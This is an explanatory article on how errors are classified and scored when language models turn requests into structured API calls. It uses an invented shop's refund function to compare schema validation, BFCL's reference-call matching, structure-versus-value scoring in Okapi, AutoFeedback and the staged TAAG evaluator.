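# How errors are measured when language models turn requests into API calls

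## What an API call contains and how it can be wrong

Function calling, or tool use, lets a language model operate other software. The model turns a request in ordinary language into a short structured instruction, and a program outside the model carries it out. Developers use it for weather look-ups, database searches and payments, and OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, gives refunds for lost orders as an example. The task is older than today's chatbots. Su, Awadallah and colleagues, in *Building Natural Language Interfaces to Web APIs* (2017), built systems that turned English commands into searches of a Microsoft mailbox or calendar. The instructions can contain mistakes, and researchers still disagree about how to count them.

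An application programming interface (API) is the set of operations that a service lets other programs request. An online shop's API might have one operation for refunding an order and another for cancelling it. A function, which many documents call a "tool", is an operation that a developer offers to a model. Each function has a name, a prose description and a schema, which is a set of machine-readable rules for the function's inputs. The schema lists the named inputs, called parameters, gives the type of each (such as text or whole number) and marks the ones that a call must include. It can also restrict a parameter to a fixed list of values. An argument value is what the model supplies for a parameter in a particular call.

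### From request to effect

The model has no direct access to the service. In the words of Anthropic's *How tool use works*, "The model never runs anything on its own." A request takes effect in five steps:

1. An application sends the model the user's request, together with the names, descriptions and schemas of the available functions.
2. The model either answers in prose or writes a call, which consists of a function's name and a set of argument values.
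3. The surrounding software parses the call, meaning that it splits the text into the name and the arguments. A validator (a program that checks data against a schema) then accepts or rejects the arguments.
4. The service carries out the operation or returns an error.
5. The application hands the result to the model, which replies to the user or makes another call.

Errors in steps 3 and 4 usually go back to the model as well. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of a standard for connecting models to outside systems, separates errors that a model can probably fix from those it probably cannot. A date in the wrong format produces a message that the model can read before it tries again. A call to a function that does not exist produces a lower-level error, which models are less likely to recover from, according to the standard. In either case, the service has done nothing yet. A wrong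 call that passes every check does take effect, so it matters which mistakes the checks can find.

### A refund as the example

Take an invented shop with a function `refund(order_id, amount_cents, reason)`. Its schema, in the widely used JSON Schema language, looks like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order_id": { "type": "string" },
    "amount_cents": { "type": "integer" },
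    "reason": { "enum": ["damaged", "late", "unwanted"] }
  },
  "required": ["order_id", "reason"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The `required` list does not include `amount_cents`, so a call may leave it out. If it does, the shop refunds the whole order. The last line forbids any parameter that the schema does not name.

Real payment services work in much the same way. On Stripe's reference page *Create a refund*, the amount is an optional whole number in the currency's smallest unit, and the reason comes from a fixed list. Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments* shows one refund request without an amount and another with an amount, which returns only part of the payment. PayPal likewise tells developers to send an empty request body for a full refund.

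A customer writes: "Refund $54 of order 8812, the lamp came scratched." The correct call is

```
refund(order_id="8812", amount_cents=5400, reason="damaged")
```

The model can copy the order number from the message, but it has to convert the amount from dollars to cents and translate "scratched" into "damaged", a word the customer never used.

Blanking out the values leaves the call template, which is the function plus the set of parameters in use:

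```
refund(order_id=_, amount_cents=_, reason=_)
```

A call's template consists of its function and parameter names, regardless of the order of the parameters. The term comes from *Compositional Generalization for Natural Language Interfaces to Web APIs* (Hosseini, Awadallah and Su, 2021), a paper on the Okapi dataset. A call has a structural error if its template is wrong, meaning that it uses the wrong function or has a missing, superfluous or misnamed parameter. It has a value error if the template is right but at least one argument value is wrong.

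### Seven ways to get the refund wrong

| Error | What the model writes | Kind | What the checks do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unparseable output | `refund(order_id="8812", amount_cents=` | No complete call | The parser fails |
| No call | "Your $54 refund is on its way." | No call | Nothing to check |
| Wrong function | `cancel_order(order_id="8812")` | Structural | Accept |
| Misnamed parameter | `refund(order_id="8812", amount=5400, reason="damaged")` | Structural | Reject |
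| Omitted amount | `refund(order_id="8812", reason="damaged")` | Structural | Accept |
| Dollars in place of cents | `refund(order_id="8812", amount_cents=54, reason="damaged")` | Value | Accept |
| Swapped digits | `refund(order_id="8821", amount_cents=5400, reason="damaged")` | Value | Accept |

Four of the seven are schema-valid, meaning the validator accepts them, although none is what the customer asked for. `cancel_order` is a real function and "8812" is a valid input for it. If the model had invented a function called `refund_order`, the software would have returned an error because no function has that name.

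The call that omits the amount has a structural error, because its template lacks a parameter that the request needs. The schema does not require that parameter, so the validator accepts the call, and the customer gets a refund for the whole order instead of $54. A validator can therefore miss a structural error, and it can also catch value errors in calls whose template is right. It would reject `amount_cents="fifty-four"`, because the schema requires a whole number, and `reason="scratched"`, because that word is not on the list of allowed values.

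The misnamed parameter fails only because of the schema's last line. JSON Schema's reference page *object* explains that a validator accepts names the schema does not list by default. Without that line, the call with `amount` in place of `amount_cents` would pass. If the shop's code then ignored the unfamiliar name, it would find no amount and refund everything, just as it would if the parameter were left out.

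Tightening the checks sometimes moves an error from one class to the other. OpenAI's guide describes a strict mode that makes calls follow the schema. It forbids unknown names, so the misnamed parameter is no longer possible. It also requires every parameter to appear, and a developer makes one optional by allowing the special value `null`. The model can no longer omit `amount_cents`, but it can write `amount_cents=null`, which a shop that still wanted to allow full refunds would presumably treat as a request to refund everything. The model has made the same mistake and the shop loses the same amount of money, but the structural error has become a value error. A lower rate of structural errors with strict mode on may therefore not mean that the model makes fewer mistakes.

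A validator can catch more errors when the developer has written more of the service's rules into the schema as machine-checkable conditions. *Improving Tool-Call Reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12* (Vincent Caldeira, Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) gives the example of a bank transfer function that requires an approval code for transfers above $10,000. When the schema states this rule only in a parameter's description, the validator accepts a large transfer without a code. Writing the rule as a machine-checkable condition makes the validator reject the same transfer before any of the bank's own code runs.

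But even a perfect schema would miss the last two errors in the table, because it contains rules about refunds in general and nothing about this customer's message. A validator would accept both 54 and 5400 as whole numbers, and both "8812" and "8821" as strings.

The service also checks the call, but it catches only some errors. Stripe returns an error for an invalid identifier and for a refund larger than what remains of the payment. A shop with similar rules would stop the call for order 8821 if no such order existed. If 8821 belonged to somebody else, the shop might well send that person $54. If the call confused dollars and cents, the shop would probably reject a refund of 540,000 cents because it exceeded the order's total, but it would accept a refund of 54 cents, which breaks no rule.

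### Where published categories draw the line

Researchers have drawn up many lists of such errors, and the lists categorize them differently. *Advancing and Benchmarking Personalized Tool Invocation for LLMs* (2025) comes closest to the division between structure and values. It sorts failures into wrong, missing and excessive tools, and missing, excessive and wrong parameters. *ToolScan* (2024), by Kokane and colleagues, has separate types for invented function names, invented argument names, wrong argument types and wrong argument values, but it counts a missing required argument as a wrong value. If a model omits a required `order_id`, the error is a missing parameter in the first list and an incorrect value in *ToolScan*, so the two would report different shares of value errors for identical output.

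*ToolCritic* (2025), which describes a system for detecting and correcting tool-use errors in dialogues, separates errors in required arguments from errors in optional ones. According to the paper, errors in required arguments usually come from failing to capture what the user wants or to match it to the function's specification, while errors in optional arguments can point to mismanagement of "non-critical parameters". The distinction is useful because a validator can detect a missing required argument but not a missing optional one. The term "non-critical" doesn't suit `amount_cents` in the refund call, though, because that optional argument determines how much money the shop pays out.

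*Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (2025) instead runs four checks on each call in order: whether the function exists, whether the arguments fit the schema, whether an earlier step or the initial input has already supplied each value, and whether the value is correct. The third check matters in longer tasks, where a model may use an order number before it has looked one up. This approach works well when every function takes a fixed set of inputs. If applied to the shop as worded, the checks would miss two of the errors in the table. The refund without an amount and `cancel_order(order_id="8812")` both use an existing function, have a number of arguments that the schema allows and contain no wrong value.

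Unparseable output and missing calls have no template to inspect, and papers also differ in how they treat them. *ToolScan* makes invalid format a separate error type. The error analysis in *Advancing and Benchmarking Personalized Tool Invocation for LLMs* covers only output in the correct format, so a model that often produced broken text could look better in that breakdown than it would in use. Missing calls are harder to judge. Emanuilov (2025), in *Teaching a Language Model to Speak the Language of Tools*, reports that Bulgarian models sometimes failed to call a function when they should have, or discussed how the function worked instead of using it. But he also wants a model to ask a question instead of making a call when a user says "book a flight to Barcelona" and gives no dates. A scorer has to distinguish these cases before counting a missing call as an error.

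### Why one percentage is not enough

The most common summary of a model's performance is the percentage of calls, or of requests, that it gets right. That figure can rank models, but it gives a developer very little idea of what to fix, because the errors in the table need different fixes.

Suppose the shop's model handles 90 of 100 refund requests correctly. The 90% score doesn't show what went wrong in the other ten, and the fix depends on that. If all ten calls omit the amount, the developer can make `amount_cents` a required parameter and move full refunds to a separate function. If the model made no call in all ten, OpenAI's guide describes a setting that forces it to call at least one function. If the model swapped digits in the order number, the developer may be able to supply the number in code, since the guide advises against making the model fill in what the application already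 knows. In the guide's refund example, the customer has already picked the order from a menu, so the function should have no `order_id` parameter. If the model confused dollars with cents, none of these changes would help, but the developer might write a clearer description or let code do the conversion.

An average can also hide differences in published results. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) reports that watt-tool-70B made correct calls 97.5% of the time for single Python functions, 74% for JavaScript and 65% for Java. The mix of errors also differs between models. On one set of Python functions, most of the models consistently produced wrong values, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced a large number of type errors. A validator catches type errors, so strict checking would help the Llama model more than a model with the same score whose values had the right type but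 were wrong.

A fix can also introduce new errors. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in tool-using systems, reports a comparison between dedicated function-calling modes and ordinary prompting on tasks that needed several calls. The dedicated modes, which ought to give cleaner output, averaged about 77.5 incorrect calls, compared with 21 for ordinary prompting. A developer who turned one on to eliminate unparseable text would want to know what kind of errors those were.

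*PluginEval* (2026) keeps the single score and also classifies failures. A request succeeds only if the model calls every required tool with correct arguments, so getting two of three calls right counts as a failure. The paper labels each failure as a missing tool, a parameter error or an unnecessary call, and divides parameter errors into missing arguments, incorrect values and mistakes about time.

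Such labels still depend on a decision about what the call should be measured against, and there are three main views:

- **Compare the call with a reference call.** The benchmark's authors record the correct call for each request in advance, and the model's call has to match it.
- **Score structure and values separately.** One score covers the template and another covers what the model put into it, so the refund of 54 cents passes on the first and fails on the second.
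- **Check what the call did.** The scorer runs the call in a test copy of the service and looks at the records afterwards, in this case at whether order 8812 shows a refund of $54.

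## Comparing the call with a reference call

To test a model on the lamp refund, a researcher can write down the correct call in advance and compare the model's call with it. The test needs only the customer's message, the function's schema and this reference call, not a real shop. A short program can make the comparison. It costs almost nothing to run and always gives the same result for the same output. No money moves, so even a mistaken $54,000 refund harms nobody.

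The best-known test of this kind is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley launched in 2024. In *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) write that the field had lacked a standard test because it is hard to decide when a call is valid and hard to collect varied functions from the real world. Reference calls make the collecting much easier. Patil and colleagues explain that their method scales to thousands of functions because it looks at the call instead of running every tool.

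Running the calls takes more work than comparing them with reference calls. Earlier versions of BFCL also had categories that executed the model's calls. NVIDIA's *BFCL Evaluation Type* lists four API keys that a tester needs for the ones that contact outside services. The answers from these services also change from day to day. Llama Stack, a toolkit from Meta, includes a port of BFCL's version 3 scoring code, in which a number from a live call passes if it is within 20% of the recorded one. For web services, the code contains an even looser check that compares only the names of the fields in the reply. A request for the weather in the wrong city would pass this check because the reply would have the same fields, but comparing the request with a reference call that names the right city would reveal the error.

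A little evidence suggests that comparing calls with reference calls, the easier method, ranks models in the same order as executing them. IBM's *Granite Code Models* (2024) reports that its 8B instruction-tuned model beat the comparable CodeLlama model by 22% when calls were compared with reference calls and by 14% when they were executed. This is only one pair of models, and the size of the lead differs between the two methods.

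### Why plain text comparison fails

The crudest comparison is string equality, which requires the model's text to equal the reference character for character. It would reject this call:

```
refund(reason='damaged', order_id='8812', amount_cents=5400)
```

An exact text comparison can mark a call as wrong even if it would make the shop pay out exactly what the customer asked for. The call fails if its parameters are in a different order from those in the reference call, if it uses single quotation marks where the reference uses double ones, or if it contains one extra space.

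Parsing both calls before comparing them removes these differences. *CallNavi, A Challenge and Empirical Study on LLM Function Calling and Routing* (2025) defines an exact match as a parsed call that is identical to the reference in structure and content. Default values can still make a correct call fail this test. Suppose order 8812 cost $80 and the customer wants a full refund. The model can leave out `amount_cents`, in which case the shop refunds the whole order, or it can write `amount_cents=8000`. Both calls are correct, but they have different templates, so no single reference call can match both.

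Free text can be hard to compare with a reference because it may have no single correct answer. In such cases, *CallNavi, A Challenge and Empirical Study on LLM Function Calling and Routing* puts a placeholder in the reference and leaves that parameter out of the strict comparison. This avoids failing good answers, but presumably lets bad values for that parameter pass too. BFCL instead lists acceptable values for each parameter.

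### How BFCL checks a call

BFCL uses AST matching. An abstract syntax tree (AST) is a parsed version of a piece of code, in which the function's name, the parameter names and the values are separate items that a program can inspect. For the lamp, the reference would look like this:

```json
{"refund": {"order_id": ["8812"], "amount_cents": [5400], "reason": ["damaged"]}}
```

Each list holds the accepted values for a parameter. An empty string in the list means that the model may omit the parameter. For the full $80 refund, the entry could be `"amount_cents": ["", 8000]`, and the call would pass whether it omitted the amount or set it to 8000.

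In Llama Stack's port, which may differ in detail from the current official code, the checker goes through the following steps and stops at the first fault:

1. It parses the model's text into function names and named arguments.
2. It counts the calls. If the request needs one call and the model writes two, the answer fails.
3. It compares the function's name with the name in the reference.
4. It looks for every parameter that the schema requires.
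5. It takes the model's first parameter and checks that both the schema and the reference list it.
6. It compares the type of the value with the schema. A whole number may stand in for a decimal, but text may not stand in for a number.
7. It looks for the value among the accepted values, then returns to step 5 for the next parameter.
8. It fails the call if the model left out a parameter that the reference lists, unless that parameter's list contains the empty string.

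Step 5 is stricter than a schema validator. If the shop added an optional `note` parameter and the model filled it in, the call would fail unless the reference listed `note`.

The parser evaluates simple arithmetic, so `amount_cents=54*100` counts as 5400. It also discards arguments without names, so the checker would report a missing `order_id` for `refund("8812", 5400, "damaged")`, even though Python would accept the call.

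Before comparing text values, the checker converts them to lower case and removes spaces and several punctuation marks, including commas, full stops and hyphens. According to a comment in the code, this keeps a model from losing a point for writing "April 1 2024" when the reference has "April 1, 2024". The rule doesn't account for paraphrases, and it can treat different values as the same. For example, if the shop took amounts as text, "54.00" would match "5400". The checker doesn't change numbers in this way, and it requires list items to be in the same order as in the reference.

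Some requests need several calls at once, such as "Refund $54 of order 8812 and $20 of order 9034, both came scratched." The checker first confirms that the model wrote two calls. It then compares the first reference call with the model's calls until one passes, sets that one aside, and does the same for the second reference call. The model can therefore write the refunds in either order. However, the checker never reconsiders a pairing. If two reference calls had overlapping lists of accepted values, the first could be paired with the only call that matched the second, and a correct answer would fail.

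### What the benchmark contains

Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* is the documentation of the Berkeley project that maintains the benchmark. The current version is BFCL v4, and the project's software package is at release 2026.3.23. The category sizes in EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, a guide to running the benchmark, add up to 5,106 cases:

| Group | Cases | What the model has to do |
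|---|---|---|
| Non-live calls | 1,150 | Answer requests that the authors curated |
| Live calls | 1,351 | Answer requests that companies and users contributed |
| Irrelevance | 1,124 | Make no call, because no function fits |
| Relevance | 16 | Make some call, because a function fits |
| Multi-turn | 800 | Complete tasks over several exchanges |
| Memory | 465 | Store information and find it again |
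| Web search | 200 | Answer questions by searching the web |

AST matching against a reference call decides the first two groups, which together make up just under half of the benchmark.

The live and non-live calls have the same four subdivisions. In "simple" cases, the model has one function and needs to make one call. In "multiple" cases, it has several functions but needs to make one call. "Parallel" cases need several calls, and "parallel multiple" cases offer several functions and need several calls. The names cause confusion. NVIDIA's documentation describes "multiple" as several calls in sequence, but the checker's code requires exactly one.

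The subdivisions vary a lot in size. Of the 1,351 live cases, 1,053 are "multiple" and only 40 need more than one call. The live score therefore mostly measures whether a model can pick one function from several and fill in its arguments, and reflects very little about parallel calls. The non-live cases are more evenly spread, with 550 simple ones (400 in Python, 100 in Java and 50 in JavaScript) and 200 in each of the other subdivisions.

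The irrelevance cases test whether a model can refrain from calling a function. In EvalScope's example, a user asks for the area of a triangle with a base of 10 metres and a height of 5 metres, and the only available function calculates body mass index from weight and height. A model could write a call with a weight of 10 and a height of 5. Any validator would accept it, since both values are numbers, but BFCL counts it as wrong.

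The scoring of these cases is rough. In Llama Stack's port, an output passes an irrelevance test if the parser finds no call in it, so a garbled attempt at a call passes just as a sensible refusal does. A model can therefore raise its irrelevance score by getting worse at writing calls. In the relevance tests, any parseable call passes, even one to the wrong function.

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) gives results that fit this pattern. One fine-tuned version of a small model fell from 88.0% to 31.4% on non-live calls, while its non-live irrelevance score rose from 88.8% to 95.8%. Its relevance score dropped from 87.5% to 62.5%, a difference of only four of the 16 cases.

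### From single calls to long tasks

BFCL began in February 2024 with single requests curated by experts. According to Gorilla, version 2 added the live cases in August 2024, and version 3 added multi-turn tasks a month later. Version 4 added web search, memory and tests of format sensitivity in July 2025. Format sensitivity is how much a model's results depend on the format of the prompt and the calls.

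When BFCL moved to longer tasks in version 3, its designers also added state-based scoring, which checks the records that the calls leave behind. A reference call suits a request with one right answer, even if a few different values are accepted. In a longer task, different sequences of calls can produce the same result, and matching calls would require the designers to list every such sequence.

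The 800 multi-turn tasks are split equally into four groups: plain tasks, tasks with a very long context, tasks that withhold a function the model needs, and tasks that withhold a piece of information. Tasks with a missing function are particularly hard for small models. In *PROOF-Gen* (August 2026), Google's Gemma 4 E4B scored 0% on 60 such tasks and Qwen3-4B scored 11.7%.

Recent results show a wide gap between scores on single calls and scores on longer tasks. The scores below come from *TOUMAII* (2026), which presents a dataset for training models to call tools; *ProCredit* (2026), which tests a training method for agents; and *Small agents should know what their tools do*. All the scores are for models before the training described in these papers.

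| Model | Source and date | Non-live | Live | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 3B | *TOUMAII*, November 2026 | – | 76.54% | 23.00% |
| Small base model | *Small agents should know what their tools do*, October 2026 | 88.0% | 76.2% | 21.9% |
| 4B base model | *ProCredit*, September 2026 | 85.73% | – | 52.38% |
| 9B base model | *ProCredit*, September 2026 | 87.19% | – | 52.25% |

These are small models, and the strongest systems of late 2026 would presumably do better. The two models in *ProCredit* score about the same as the one in *Small agents should know what their tools do* on non-live calls but more than twice as high on multi-turn tasks, so a good score on single calls is a poor predictor of performance on multi-turn tasks.

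*Agent-Reflex* (2026) notes that BFCL's overall score is not a simple mean of its category scores. In the summary columns, the official software also counts any category that a tester skipped as zero. *TOUMAII* reports 37.76% overall for Granite 4.1 3B but excludes web search because it requires an outside service. A reader who compared that figure with one from a full run could underrate the model. *DRVEXO-4B-Unified* (2026) avoids this problem by reporting its result on the 3,641 single-turn cases separately and not calling it an overall score.

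The checker is repeatable, but scores can change with the harness, the software that supplies the prompts, passes calls to the tools and handles errors. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UniACE*, ran BFCL with its original success criteria but their own harness. Qwen3-30B-A3B fell from 85.8% to 69.7% on non-live calls, while Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 36.3% to 61.4% on multi-turn tasks. Differences this large could easily exceed the gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

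A model's output can also vary between runs. *CAREFUL-Bench* (November 2026) ran open models twice on the 800 multi-turn tasks, under conditions that made no difference to the test. Between 22 and 147 verdicts changed, depending on the model, even though the sampling settings left almost no deliberate randomness. Total scores can be steadier than individual verdicts. In *PROOF-Gen*, Gemma 4 E4B scored 12.5% on 240 tasks in each of three runs.

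### Seven wrong refunds and one score

The seven wrong responses to the lamp request all fail BFCL's checker. The checker looks up a type for every parameter, so the shop would first have to add `"type": "string"` to `reason` in its schema. The results would then be:

| Error | Where the check stops | Error code | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unparseable output | Parsing | `ast_decoder:decoder_failed` | 0 |
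| No call | Parsing | `ast_decoder:decoder_failed` | 0 |
| Wrong function | Function name | `simple_function_checker:wrong_func_name` | 0 |
| Misnamed parameter | Unexpected parameter | `simple_function_checker:unexpected_param` | 0 |
| Omitted amount | Absent parameter | `simple_function_checker:missing_optional` | 0 |
| Dollars in place of cents | Accepted values | `value_error:others` | 0 |
| Swapped digits | Accepted values | `value_error:string` | 0 |

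Comparison with the reference call caught the four wrong calls that no schema could detect, including the refund of 54 cents and the refund on somebody else's order.

Critics object that this kind of score merges very different faults. All seven errors get a zero, although they need different fixes. The score loses even more detail when a request needs several calls. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) scores a sample of 309 BFCL cases by the same all-or-nothing rule as *PluginEval*, so one wrong refund among several fails the whole case.

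Defenders can reply that the strictness is deliberate, since a refund with one wrong value is still a wrong refund. They can also point out that the checker's error codes already record where each call failed, so a researcher could sort them into structural errors and value errors without designing a new benchmark.

The codes help, but they are less informative than they look. A sentence with no call in it gets the same code as a call that breaks off halfway. If one of several parallel refund calls has a wrong amount, the main code is `cannot_find_match`, and the researcher has to search a nested list of errors to find out why.

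A more serious problem is that the checker stops at the first fault. Take a call with two mistakes, a wrong order number and a misnamed amount:

```
refund(order_id="8821", amount=5400, reason="damaged")
refund(amount=5400, order_id="8821", reason="damaged")
```

The two lines are the same call with the parameters in a different order. The checker gives the first line the code for a wrong text value and the second the code for an unexpected parameter. A tally of codes would therefore count the first as a value error and the second as a structural error, although both have the same wrong template.

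Reported results can also leave out the error codes. Llama Stack's port works out the code for each case but returns only the score. The official software's summary tables break scores down by category of task, such as live or multi-turn, so they can show that a model struggles with parallel calls but not whether it chose the wrong functions or filled in the wrong values.

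## Scoring the structure and the values separately

BFCL's checker produces error codes while computing a single score. Other researchers want the breakdown to be the main result, with one score for the call's template and another for its values. They argue that each kind of error needs its own repair, as the failed refunds showed. A shorter list of functions may stop a model from calling ones that don't exist, and enforcing the schema may stop it from leaving out required fields, but neither change helps if the model invents values. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025), a survey, similarly divides the task into deciding whether a tool is needed, choosing one, identifying the parameters and generating a value for each.

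### Early work on web APIs

Su and colleagues published the first end-to-end method for building natural-language interfaces to web APIs in 2017, and they scored each call as a whole. A typical command was "How many unread emails about PhD application do I have?" The correct call filters for unread messages, searches for "PhD application" and counts the results. They generated more than a thousand possible calls for each API in advance, and their models ranked these calls by how well they fitted the command. A command counted as correct if the right call ranked first. The best model scored 57.3% on email and 45.3% on calendar searches.

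A single score was the natural choice for this design. A call with the wrong search term and a call without the counting step were both wrong entries in the ranking. Many of the values were also simple. For dates, the calls contained abstract values such as "today", which software later converted into a real date.

Su and colleagues sorted errors by kind only for the crowd workers they had paid to reword generated commands. Of the 400 rewordings they checked, 17.4% were wrong. In about half of these, the worker had left out a parameter, and in the other half the worker had misunderstood one, for example by asking for ascending order when the call sorted in descending order.

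In 2021, Hosseini and colleagues built a larger dataset, Okapi, with 22,508 questions and 9,019 different calls for searching documents, emails and calendars. They objected that evaluations of related systems, such as those that turn questions into database queries, replaced names and other values with placeholders. Such a test counts a search for files by the wrong person as correct, because it checks only that the call filters by author. Models tested on Okapi had to produce complete calls that a service could execute, such as `SEARCH(finance)` rather than `SEARCH(placeholder)`.

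*Agent Seer* (2026), which describes a system for generating test scenarios from tool specifications, points out that scores based on matching names miss a common failure in chains of calls. A model can carry an outdated or wrong value from one call to the next even though every call is syntactically valid. *Agent Seer* therefore scores individual arguments as well.

### What Okapi's errors show

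Hosseini and colleagues did use placeholders for another purpose, which was to design a hard test. They replaced the values in each call with placeholders to get its template, then divided the data so that no template appeared in both the training and the test set. A model might train on calls that search by keyword and on calls that sort by date, then be tested on a question that needs both. In another test, the training calls had two or three parameters and the test calls had four to seven.

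They scored both tests by exact match, regardless of the order of the parameters. The averages over the three kinds of data were:

| Model | New templates | More parameters |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 31.7% | 0% |
| Transformer with copying | 78.5% | 9.6% |
| T5-Base | 32.7% | 14.35% |

The models handled unfamiliar combinations of parameters much better than longer calls. The test was designed around structure, but its scores mix structure with values, so they don't show why the Transformer did so well on new templates. The Transformer could copy words from the question into the call, which should help with names and search terms. T5-Base, a general pre-trained language model, had no such mechanism, and Hosseini and colleagues blame this for many of its mistakes in choosing parameters and values. But the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, could also copy words, and it did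 no better than T5-Base.

To find out more, the researchers sorted some of T5-Base's errors by hand. For each test, they took 100 wrong outputs from each of the three kinds of data:

| Fault | New templates | More parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid call, or stray text at the end | 45% | 37% |
| Missing parameter | 10% | 30% |
| Extra parameter | 13% | 9% |
| Mixed category: faults in parameters or in values | 30% | 21% |
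| Mistake in the dataset | 2% | 3% |

Because of the mixed category, we can tell whether structural or value errors are more common on longer calls, but not on new templates. On longer calls, missing and extra parameters make up 39% of the errors, so structural errors outnumber value errors even if all of the mixed 21% are value errors. On new templates, the clear structural errors make up only 23%, so value errors are more common if the mixed 30% are mostly wrong values, but structural errors are much more common if they are mostly misspelt parameter names.

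Later error lists have the same problem. Emanuilov separates calls to the wrong function from calls with wrong parameters, but his "wrong parameters" class covers both incomplete arguments and incorrect ones. This class was the most common error in his fine-tuned Bulgarian models. A developer who wanted to improve the models would have to read the failed calls to find out whether to work on missing fields or on wrong values.

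### Matching the repair to the error

If different errors need different repairs, telling a model what kind of error it made should help it correct more of them. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *AutoFeedback*. Their software checks, in order, whether there is a call at all, whether it has the right function, whether its parameter names are valid and whether its values are right. It then sends the model a message specific to the error. If the model chose the wrong function, for instance, the message includes a suggestion based on the similarity between the user's request and the functions' descriptions.

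On API-Bank, a set of simulated API tasks, GPT-3.5 Turbo got 62.52% of calls right without feedback. Feedback that named one of four broad types of error raised this to 81.02%, and naming more detailed types raised it to 83.57%. A different method, which told the model only whether it had succeeded, reached 76.38%. Most of the improvement therefore came from retrying with any feedback, and more precise diagnosis added a few points.

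The same experiment included a method that repaired only the structure, by giving the model a fixed call template and having it fill in the values. No call had an invalid parameter name, but 29.37% of the calls had errors that Liu and colleagues classed as wrong values, and only 54.35% were correct. This supports the claim that fixing one kind of error can leave another uncorrected.

The share of wrong values may be too high, however, because the class for values includes any error that the earlier checks missed. The class for parameter names covers only names that the documentation doesn't list, so a call that left out `amount_cents` would probably count as a value error.

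### The three stages of TAAG

*RGFC* (Garimella, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) presents the most detailed recent version of this approach, an evaluator called TAAG, and a dataset called RFCD. TAAG builds on *SAAG* (2026), a workshop paper in which the same researchers tested three small models with lists of 5, 10 and 15 functions.

TAAG compares the model's call with the available functions, the schema and the user's request rather than with a reference call, so a developer could also run it on live requests where nobody has written down the right answer. It has three stages and stops at the first one the call fails.

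**Stage 1** checks whether the function's name is in the registry, the list of functions that the model received. If it isn't, TAAG measures how similar it is to the nearest name on the list. A high score suggests that the model garbled a real name, and a low one suggests that it made the name up.

**Stage 2: the fields.** TAAG compares the parameter names in the call with the schema and calculates two figures:

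```
required-parameter recall =
    required parameters present in the call
    / all required parameters in the schema

spurious-parameter rate =
    parameters in the call that resemble nothing in the schema
    / all parameters in the call
```

Suppose the model writes `refund(order_id="8812", colour="brass")`. The schema requires `order_id` and `reason`, and the call includes only `order_id`, so the recall is 1/2. Of the call's two parameters, `colour` is not in the schema, so the spurious rate is also 1/2. If a parameter name is not in the schema but has a similarity of at least 0.8 to one that is, TAAG treats it as a misspelling and leaves it out of the spurious rate. To pass, a call needs a recall of 1, a spurious rate of 0 and no misspelt names.

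**Stage 3: the values.** This stage tests grounding, which means whether the user's request supports each value. TAAG does this by looking for the value in the text of the request and giving it a penalty:

- 0 if the value is in the request. Text has to match whole words, regardless of capital letters, and a number has to equal a number in the request.
- For other text, 1 minus its similarity to the closest passage in the request.
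- 1 for a number that is not in the request, if the request contains other numbers.

If the request contains no numbers at all, TAAG doesn't test numerical values. The call passes if its penalties add up to zero.

In one of the dataset's examples, a user asks for a new random password, and the reference call sets the length to 12, which the user never mentioned. Under the rule about numbers, 12 passes the grounding test because the request contains no numbers. A length of 1 would pass for the same reason.

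Garimella and colleagues acknowledge that matching words can penalise valid paraphrases and values that a model has correctly inferred. They give a stock's ticker symbol, inferred from the company's name, as an example of a value that the test leaves out. But their formula leaves out only non-text values, so a ticker symbol, which is text, would normally fail the test.

### How to read the rates for each stage

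Because TAAG stops at the first failure, the rates for the later stages are conditional: each describes only the calls that got that far. Suppose a model writes 100 calls:

| Check | Calls checked | Calls passed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Fields | 90 | 81 | 90% |
| Values | 81 | 63 | 78% |

The overall pass rate is 63%, the product of the three rates. The model got the values right in 78% of the 81 calls that passed both earlier checks, not in 78% of all its calls. The accuracy of the values in the other 19 is unknown.

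Checking values only in calls that pass the name and field checks can make a worse model look better. Suppose only 50 of another model's 100 calls pass the name and field checks, and 45 of those pass the value check. Its value rate is 90%, compared with the first model's 78%, but it produced 18 fewer passing calls. Its rate may be higher because the 50 calls that reached the value check came from the easiest requests.

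The value rate can also fall after a developer fixes the missing fields, because more calls then reach the value check and some of these may be for harder requests. Reporting how many of the 100 calls had their first failure at each check is safer. In the example, 10 failed on the name, 9 on the fields and 18 on the values, and 63 passed. These figures add up to 100, so a reader can compare them between models.

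BFCL's error codes can change with the order of the parameters. TAAG avoids this problem by checking all the names before any of the values, so it always classes a call with a misnamed amount parameter and a wrong order number as a field error. However, it still doesn't report the wrong order number until the name is fixed.

Other evaluators also check in sequence but use different stages. *VAKRA* (2026), a benchmark for questions that need several steps, first checks whether the tools returned the necessary information. If they did, a language model judges the final answer. Each failure is assigned to the earliest stage that went wrong, so a low number of bad final answers could mean that few attempts reached the final stage.

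### Longer lists of functions

Garimella and colleagues used TAAG to test what happens when a model has to choose from more functions. They took requests that needed at most one call from BFCL, Glaive Function Calling v2 and Tool-Call-Data. For each request, they made lists of different lengths by adding randomly chosen functions to the correct one, keeping the request and the correct answer the same. The lists had 5 to 500 functions for BFCL and Tool-Call-Data, and up to 3,000 for Glaive. The full dataset has 79,798 different tasks and almost 1.2 million combinations of tasks and lists.

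They tested six models of about 4 billion parameters or fewer, including Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 4 E4B and Granite 4 3B. The average pass rates were:

| Source | Up to 50 functions, one attempt | 100 or more, one attempt | Up to 50, with retries | 100 or more, with retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 0.626 | 0.091 | 0.730 | 0.199 |
| Glaive | 0.654 | 0.244 | 0.750 | 0.427 |
| Tool-Call-Data | 0.649 | 0.133 | 0.734 | 0.242 |

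Garimella and colleagues conclude that the length of the function list hurt performance more than anything else they varied. They think additional functions make the correct one harder to pick, since each is another candidate with its own name and requirements.

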